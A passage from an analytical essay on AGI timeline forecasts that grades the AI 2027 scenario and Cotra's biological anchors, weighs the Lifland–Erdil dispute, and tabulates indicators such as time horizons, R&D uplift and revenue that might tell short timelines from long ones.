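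The comparison leaves out most of the real sceptics. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, about four-fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s. We can't tell from this survey how accurately people who think AGI is fifty years away would have forecast.

Several well-known forecasters placed high. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413, and three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st. The three did well on Cybench and public concern, but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Staff who did badly could have stayed anonymous, so these ranks may overstate how well the group did.

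AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts run to the end of the year, so nobody can grade them all yet.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, told a single detailed story, so graders can check whether events are following it and how quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier for its numerical predictions. A multiplier of 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

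Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, with large differences between measures:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, the most successful subject, which was mostly on pace, so that subject counts seven times when each prediction is counted separately.

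They prefer to average by category because they are mainly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI system. That reason is sensible, and averaging by category gave them the lower grade. Someone who cares most about whether companies are building data centres on schedule could reasonably prefer the other method.

The choice affects the dates. In the scenario, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. From April 2025, these events were 1.75 and 2.75 years away. At 65% of the pace they take longer:

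1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years, which gives late 2027

2.75 / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years, which gives mid-2029

The other averages give different dates by the same calculation.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | lowest average by category | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | headline figure | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | mean of single predictions | summer 2027 | late 2028 |
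| 84% | median of single predictions | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |

These dates assume the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The calculation also assumes that the rest of the story is right. A reader commenting on the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Success with the first wouldn't show that the second is true. The objection is fair, because the 65% measures only the pace of the steady improvement, and stretching the dates to match that pace is not evidence about whether AI will suddenly take over office work.

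#### Which graph counts?

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo are right to report both numbers, because the corrected path is a better test of the model and the graph is a better test of what the forecasters told the public. Forecasters could explain away a lot of misses if they could replace a published prediction with the one they had meant to publish.

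A pace of 1.04 in 2025 is also weak evidence about 2026, because the path gets much steeper, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April, before METR added Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than six doublings in about eight months.

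#### The 17% grade

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this is the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario's rapid finish depends on AI improving itself. On this view, the 65% mostly reflects things that matter less, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the grade was harsh. When he and his colleagues wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They have since lowered their estimate for early 2025, but the grade still measures progress from the old estimate.

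The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured pace, as an invented example shows. Suppose the forecasters thought that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.20 in April and predicted 1.40 by December. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.23 in December. Measured from the old starting point, the factor rose by 0.03 instead of 0.20, or 15% of the predicted pace, while measured from the corrected one it rose by 0.18, or 90%.

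Lifland gave the same main reason, but said the 17% meant progress was "17% slower" than predicted. This can't be right if the figure is an ordinary pace multiplier, because progress that is 17% slower has a multiplier of 0.83. The critic corrected the article after hearing from both men. Their explanation makes the 17% less damning, but they had still been wrong about how useful AI was when they wrote.

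#### The 2026 updates

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues regraded the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. At 75% of that pace, AI that can fully automate coding would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo added that at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

This grade can't be compared directly with the earlier 65%, because the two don't cover the same predictions. The August version dropped older ones, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses, so dropping it probably raised the grade. Dropping the predictions about computing power may have lowered it. We can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress without recalculating the old grade on the new list.

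The biggest miss in August was public interest in AI, because the survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase. They now wonder whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but they still recorded it as a miss. They also judged that the scenario's section on mid-2026 had mostly failed, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort. That section was more accurate in placing Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, since the forecasters estimate the real gap at about seven.

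As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no newer grading, but some later evidence seems to support the scenario. In the scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the forecasters have calculated a factor of 1.7 from METR's November report on Anthropic. If that estimate holds, the measure with the worst grade has nearly caught up with the forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion a year, compared with the $55 billion forecast for the scenario's leading company in 2026.

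#### Forecasters who mark their own work

Many predictions in the scenario have no numbers, which leaves a grader more room to be generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of these predictions to be on pace, but readers on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed some of their judgments.

The scenario had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead. The forecasters have since estimated its lead at zero to two months, and they accept that the race is closer than they predicted. One reader noted that they didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the new estimate. The same reader gave a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had defined the word.

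Another critic objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, but Anthropic had done so because it couldn't rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than having found it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

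Some predictions were also too easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it, so it shouldn't earn any credit as a prediction.

Nathan Benaich's team also grades its own predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the team's ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The team warns readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion, and publishes a reason for each verdict so that others can disagree.

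Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to compare influential models with events as they unfold. Lifland and Kokotajlo have made this fairly easy by publishing their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet. An outside grader could also choose the categories and weights without knowing which choice would improve the forecast's score.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. It estimated how much "effective compute" transformative AI would need and how quickly the supply was growing, then calculated when the supply would be large enough. Effective compute is the amount of computing power used in training, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it.

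Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox checked the speed of growth in 2025 by comparing real figures with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson. Davidson had published a version of Cotra's model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Crox took the real figures from Epoch AI. In this table, the expected growth of computing power is derived from the other two expected figures.

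| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

About three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't yet work on that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the study had used a fairly easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she'd spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part.

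A simplified calculation shows how much the error matters. Alexander describes the distance as about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6 times a year, that takes almost 22 years:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the required increase takes less than 12 years. Counting from 2020, that moves the forecast date from about 2042 to about 2032. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 2033. The real models are more complicated than this calculation, but Crox got 2030 when he put the new figures into Davidson's version.

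Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was impressively good but that one bad number made its date wrong. We can observe how fast effective compute has grown, so we know that Cotra's growth rates were too low. But Alexander calls her date about twenty years too late only because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner. If AGI arrives in 2052, Cotra's median will have been nearly right, and most of today's forecasts will have been too early.

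The 2030 date also does not confirm the model, because nobody has checked how much effective compute AGI needs. At the faster growth rate, the date depends little on that amount. If AGI needs a thousand times more than Cotra thought, the delay is less than three years, compared with more than five at her rate. The superexponential curve in the first *AI 2027* model has the same weakness.

Some early criticisms of Cotra's forecast have held up well. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model depended on one or two assumptions, chiefly that chips would keep getting cheaper, and briefly mentioned that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about chips but right about the danger of relying on so few assumptions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, predicted faster progress in algorithms than Cotra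 did, though he had two more years of data. He also said her forecast was too confident because it used single numbers for important quantities instead of ranges.

This last criticism is probably the most useful. Cotra let readers change her assumptions with an online tool, but her own forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. If she had used a wide range for algorithmic progress, the same model would have given a higher chance of AGI in the early 2030s without any new facts.

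Alexander concludes instead that an imperfect forecast can be wrong in either direction, so its flaws are no reason to assume that AGI is far away. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, was more interested in forecasts that identify new kinds of events than in those that put numbers on familiar ones. Cotra's report deserves some credit by that standard, since Alexander says it introduced the idea of time horizons.

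### Why some records overshoot and others undershoot

Jessica Taylor's yearly list seems to show that people overestimate AI. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The other underestimated it, and was Taylor's own prediction from 2023 that language models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle.

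Some forecasts were far off. One person expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when the highest score Taylor found was 37.2%. A third gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026 is correct, one of those problems was solved only about a year later than he forecast, though by a different company.

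In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave it a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* judges from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. One reason may be that the median expert expects time horizons to grow too slowly. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland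 had recently estimated a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would bring the horizon to between five and six and a half hours by then.

Both results can be true, because Taylor and the institute chose their forecasters differently. Taylor collects predictions that caught her attention, and she notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Suppose a benchmark score is going to rise by 40 points, and a thousand people predict rises spread evenly between 10 and 70. Their average is exactly right. If only predictions above 55 attract attention, a list of well-known predictions will contain only overestimates. A panel of cautious experts whose predictions are spread evenly between 10 and 50 will average 30 and look too pessimistic.

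The form of the questions matters as much. Many predictions on Taylor's list are that something will happen by a certain date, so they are wrong only if it happens later or not at all. If it happens long before the deadline, the prediction counts as correct, even though the forecaster may have badly underestimated progress. A question that asks for a number can reveal both overestimates and underestimates of progress.

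Checking a survey before its deadline causes the opposite bias, because underestimates show up before overestimates. If the time horizon passes 3.4 hours in June, the expert forecast for December is already too low, but if progress is slow, nobody can tell whether the forecast was too high until the year ends. The institute's judgement of its experts is therefore less reliable until more of their forecasts reach their deadlines.

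The AI Digest survey avoided both of these problems on its numerical questions because respondents gave figures that were graded after the year ended. The median forecast was too low for revenue and Cybench, too high for public concern and SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

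## What observations would tell short timelines from long ones?

In the AI Digest survey, people with earlier and later timelines forecast a year of benchmark scores about equally well. Sarma and colleagues find that people expect benchmark scores to keep rising whether or not they think present methods are enough for AGI, so rising scores give neither side much reason to change its mind. An observation can tell short timelines from long ones only if the two sides give it different probabilities, so we need to know what they disagree about.

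### Lifland's gaps and Erdil's revenue curve

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. In an online discussion before *AI 2027* came out, Lifland gave AI about a 50% chance of mastering RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, by the end of 2025. He thought a system that had done so would still need to handle longer projects, tasks with poorer feedback and large codebases, and to become much cheaper or faster than people. After allowing time to close these gaps and others he might have missed, he found it plausible that AI would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold by the end of 2028. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses a version of this method, called "benchmarks-and-gaps".

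Lifland treats a high score as a starting point for estimating the remaining distance to AGI, not as a sign that AGI has arrived. He was very unsure of that estimate, and conceded that the data then available came nowhere near refuting someone who expected the gaps to take a long time to close.

The best RE-Bench score reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, above the human experts' score of 1. But Epoch AI notes that this result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the highest possible average for all seven is about 1.8 by its figures. The tasks are also very "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. AI had come fairly close to Lifland's starting point by the date he gave, but this is only weak evidence about how fast the gaps will close.

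FutureSearch and Lifland also disagreed about that, although they contributed to the same forecast. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a median of November 2033 for the superhuman coder. Its model alone gives January 2032, and considerations outside the model add almost two years.

Another participant in Lifland's discussion proposed a further gap, the ability to invent new concepts. His example was belief propagation, a method of reasoning about probabilities that Judea Pearl came up with in 1982. It doesn't need fast computers, so he doubted that automated engineers would have found it any sooner. A reader replied that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted data, a connection the reader had recognised in 1996. An AI that could read every paper might have made the connection decades earlier. The example supports both sides,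 since AI might do a lot for research by linking known ideas and still be unable to supply the idea that AGI needs.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts when AI will automate remote work and argues that no benchmark captures the ability to do so. He put his median about 20 years away and gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. He considers revenue the most reliable trend to extend, and uses Nvidia's revenue because the chip maker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both AI companies and large technology firms.

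To get a date, he estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled this up to the whole world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and settled on $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years.

Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation. In his central forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take:

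(1.43⁷ − 1) / 0.43 ≈ 26 years

He says the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter, because any slowdown would put the date decades away. But his long timeline depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. The same calculation gives about 15 years if growth slows by 20% with each doubling, and about 10 years if it slows by 10%.

When Erdil wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's growth was already slowing. Its annualised revenue had been rising by roughly $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth rate was falling. Revenue has since risen much faster. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) reports growth of 106% in the year to July 2026, which works out at an average rise of about $50 billion a quarter in annualised revenue. If revenue kept growing by 106% a year, it would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032, in line with his seven to eight years.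 By his own measure, he should now put the probability of automation within ten years of his essay above 30%.

Nvidia's revenue could overstate or understate how much work AI does. It measures what companies spend on chips, so a bubble would raise it even if AI did little useful work. Competition could also make AI labour so cheap that it replaces every remote worker long before Nvidia's revenue reaches $20 trillion a year.

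Erdil also argues that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the remote workers it replaces. He infers this from the speed of computers, which are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as online research. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so their capacity would have to double about eleven times to match. If remote workers are a tenth of humanity, matching only their brains would take about eight doublings.

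Lifland and Erdil disagree most sharply about when AI will speed up AI research. Lifland's argument depends on this happening well before AI can do most other jobs. Erdil doesn't expect substantial acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, because research also needs experiments and real-world data. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments on this point were "not very strong".

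In November, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. This favours Lifland's view, because people still do most of the work in the economy. If the estimate is correct, Erdil was wrong about the order of events, although twofold is much less than tenfold.

### Impressive or useful?

Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become impressive at the rate short timelines predict, but useful at the rate long ones do. This pattern has two rival explanations. One is that the systems are already useful, but organisations adopt them slowly because they have to deal with regulators, legal liability and their own procedures. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. The other explanation is that the systems lack abilities that ordinary work requires.

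Patel favours missing abilities over slow adoption as an explanation because of his own experience. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models "5/10" at these short language tasks and lengthened his timeline. Slow adoption can't explain his results, since he was keen to use AI and faced no bureaucracy. But he is one user, and his tasks have no clear right answer, which makes them harder to train for than coding.

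Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, emphasises models' ability to learn on the job. AI companies pay for training environments that teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills by themselves, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

A company might also train a model on coding because models can't yet learn on the job, then use it to help find a method that lets later models do so. That training would be worthwhile even if AGI were only a few years away. Patel's argument is stronger for training models to use Excel, which does much less to speed up AI research. If companies keep buying large numbers of training environments for skills like Excel, they probably don't expect a human-like learner very soon.

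The two explanations imply different results for firms that adopt AI fully. If slow adoption is the problem, a firm that rebuilds its work around AI should soon produce far more with the same staff, and its slower rivals should lose customers. If AI systems lack necessary abilities, even that firm's gains should level off, because its employees will still have to correct the systems' mistakes and remember things for them. New firms are a particularly good test because they have no old procedures to replace.

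Experiments with individual workers give some evidence that AI systems lacked abilities the work required. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks beyond them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster, so workers' own reports are poor evidence of how useful AI is. Both experiments used systems that are now old.

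Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). These programmers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption by individuals can't explain the small effect on the final product. Their organisations may have been slow to change how they review and release code, or much of the extra code may have had little value.

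McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If adoption were the only obstacle, we would expect profits to rise as it spreads. But a single flat year is consistent with the "productivity J-curve" described by economists who study such technologies, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before they benefit.

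Revenue suggests that AI is quickly becoming more useful. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $67 billion at a yearly rate, was more than twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning together at the end of 2025. But Erdil observed in 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent chip (the H100 was then Nvidia's standard AI chip), and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out. Revenue had grown only because companies were running more chips, even though the models had improved greatly. Revenue per chip would therefore be a better test than total revenue of whether each system is becoming more useful.

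Anthropic has almost fully adopted AI. METR's estimate suggests that AI can make a large difference to a firm that relies on it heavily, as the slow-adoption explanation predicts. The result may not apply to other industries, because Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well and do a lot of coding, which AI does best.

### Thresholds set in advance

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is easier to test if the forecaster also says what should happen before then. Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true, and regretted that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions.

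Two people in a 2025 online discussion agreed quite quickly that one such observation would be whether METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can handle continued. The more sceptical one was fairly sure that this length wouldn't grow 16-fold in two years. He said he would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued, and the other said he would lengthen his timeline significantly if it faltered. METR has since put the 50% time horizon at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. That is a 16-fold increase in little more than a year, though the Mythos figure is at the edge of what METR can measure.

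Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points again, it would pass half in early 2027.

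Passing half might matter less than it seems because, as Sarma and colleagues note, companies may need more automation just to maintain their present pace, for example if the remaining problems are harder. A measure of research speed avoids this difficulty. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress, and in September the company had not found one. METR's later estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and a single estimate can't show that the acceleration is sustained.

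Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who doubt present methods are enough should watch training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for needing a new method would weaken if models trained at that scale handled unfamiliar problems reliably, and strengthen if they still failed. But nobody yet has a good test for telling real generalisation from recombination of training examples.

Their report also warns against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were supposed to last without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is good advice for governments, but a forecaster can promise to change a probability without committing anyone to a law.

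The forum post *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* attaches a bet to each of five disagreements. It claims that optimistic answers to three of the questions imply a median of 2026–2029, and that pessimistic answers to any two imply a date after 2040. These rules contradict each other when someone gives three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones.

Some of the bets are better than that rule. One is that revenue per H100 will exceed $100,000 a year by the end of 2027 if timelines are short and stay near $10,000 otherwise. A reader asked whether the $10,000 was an average or what one additional chip would earn, which the bet would need to specify. Another bet treats a three-quarters cut in training time within 18 months as evidence that AI is improving its own software, but as a reader objected, a company could make the same cut by using more chips.

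The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up R&D, along with company revenues and valuations, coding time horizons and several other benchmarks. Lifland and Kokotajlo caution that faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments must wait for computing power. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median reported coding speed-up was twofold. If coding takes half of a project's time, doubling its speed makes the whole project only 1.33 times as fast.

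The next table uses these thresholds and the forecasts described earlier. "Own" means the forecasters made the prediction themselves, and "inferred" means it follows from their arguments or from someone else's threshold.

| Observation and date | Short timelines | Long timelines | Latest reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 120 hours at *AI 2027*'s pace (own); 5 to 6.5 hours at Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April growth rates (inferred) | 3.4 hours, median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey (own) | 1.5 hours in April 2026, before METR added Mythos Preview | 35-fold for *AI 2027*, under twofold for the April rates |
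| R&D uplift, end of 2026 | 1.9 in *AI 2027* (own) | close to 1, from Erdil's argument (inferred) | about 1.7 at Anthropic, November 2026 | nearly twofold |
| Share of AI research that AI leads without human rescue, end of 2027 | over half (inferred) | under half (inferred) | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, but under human supervision | depends on what counts as rescue |
| Leading AI company's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion in *AI 2027* (own) | about $43 billion, from Erdil's slowdown (inferred) | about $67 billion | 1.3-fold |
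| Yearly revenue per H100, end of 2027 | over $100,000 (inferred) | about $10,000 or less (inferred) | about $10,000 in April 2025 | tenfold |
| Growth of labour productivity in a rich country, 2028–2030 | 6% a year (inferred) | 1 to 2% a year (inferred) | no clear effect of AI in national statistics, early 2026 | large, but known only after 2030 |
| Learning on the job, end of 2028 | improves over weeks like a new employee (inferred) | needs separate training for each skill (inferred) | add-on memory in limited form | large, but nobody has an agreed measure |

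The $43 billion figure comes from applying Erdil's slowdown to OpenAI, whose annualized revenue rose from $5.5 billion to about $20 billion during 2025. The predictions for short and long timelines are so close that revenue at the end of 2026 could hardly have distinguished between them, and Anthropic has already passed both. Several more years of revenue would be a better test, because the effect of Erdil's slowdown grows with each doubling.

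It will also take longer to distinguish the forecasts by time horizons. *AI 2027*'s pace is far from the experts' forecast, but its authors no longer expect that pace. The difference between their newer rates and the experts' can be smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model. At the April rates, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in February or March 2027. At the rate implied by the institute's medians, it would do so around September. By the end of 2028, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about eight.

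R&D uplift is the most informative of these measures so far, because the two sides expect clearly different values and a recent estimate exists. It would be more informative if Erdil had given a number. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of who or what wrote each piece of code, belongs to the companies, and they suggest that a trusted group of outsiders could have access to it.

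Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence, would begin in 2027. Part of the difficulty is that the 120-hour horizon in the table, about three working weeks, comes from their original model, while a trajectory with the same pace in their newer model reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. A one-month horizon would be ahead of schedule on the old model and far behind on the new one. To use time horizons as a test of takeoff in 2027, they would have to choose between the models before METR publishes its next measurement.
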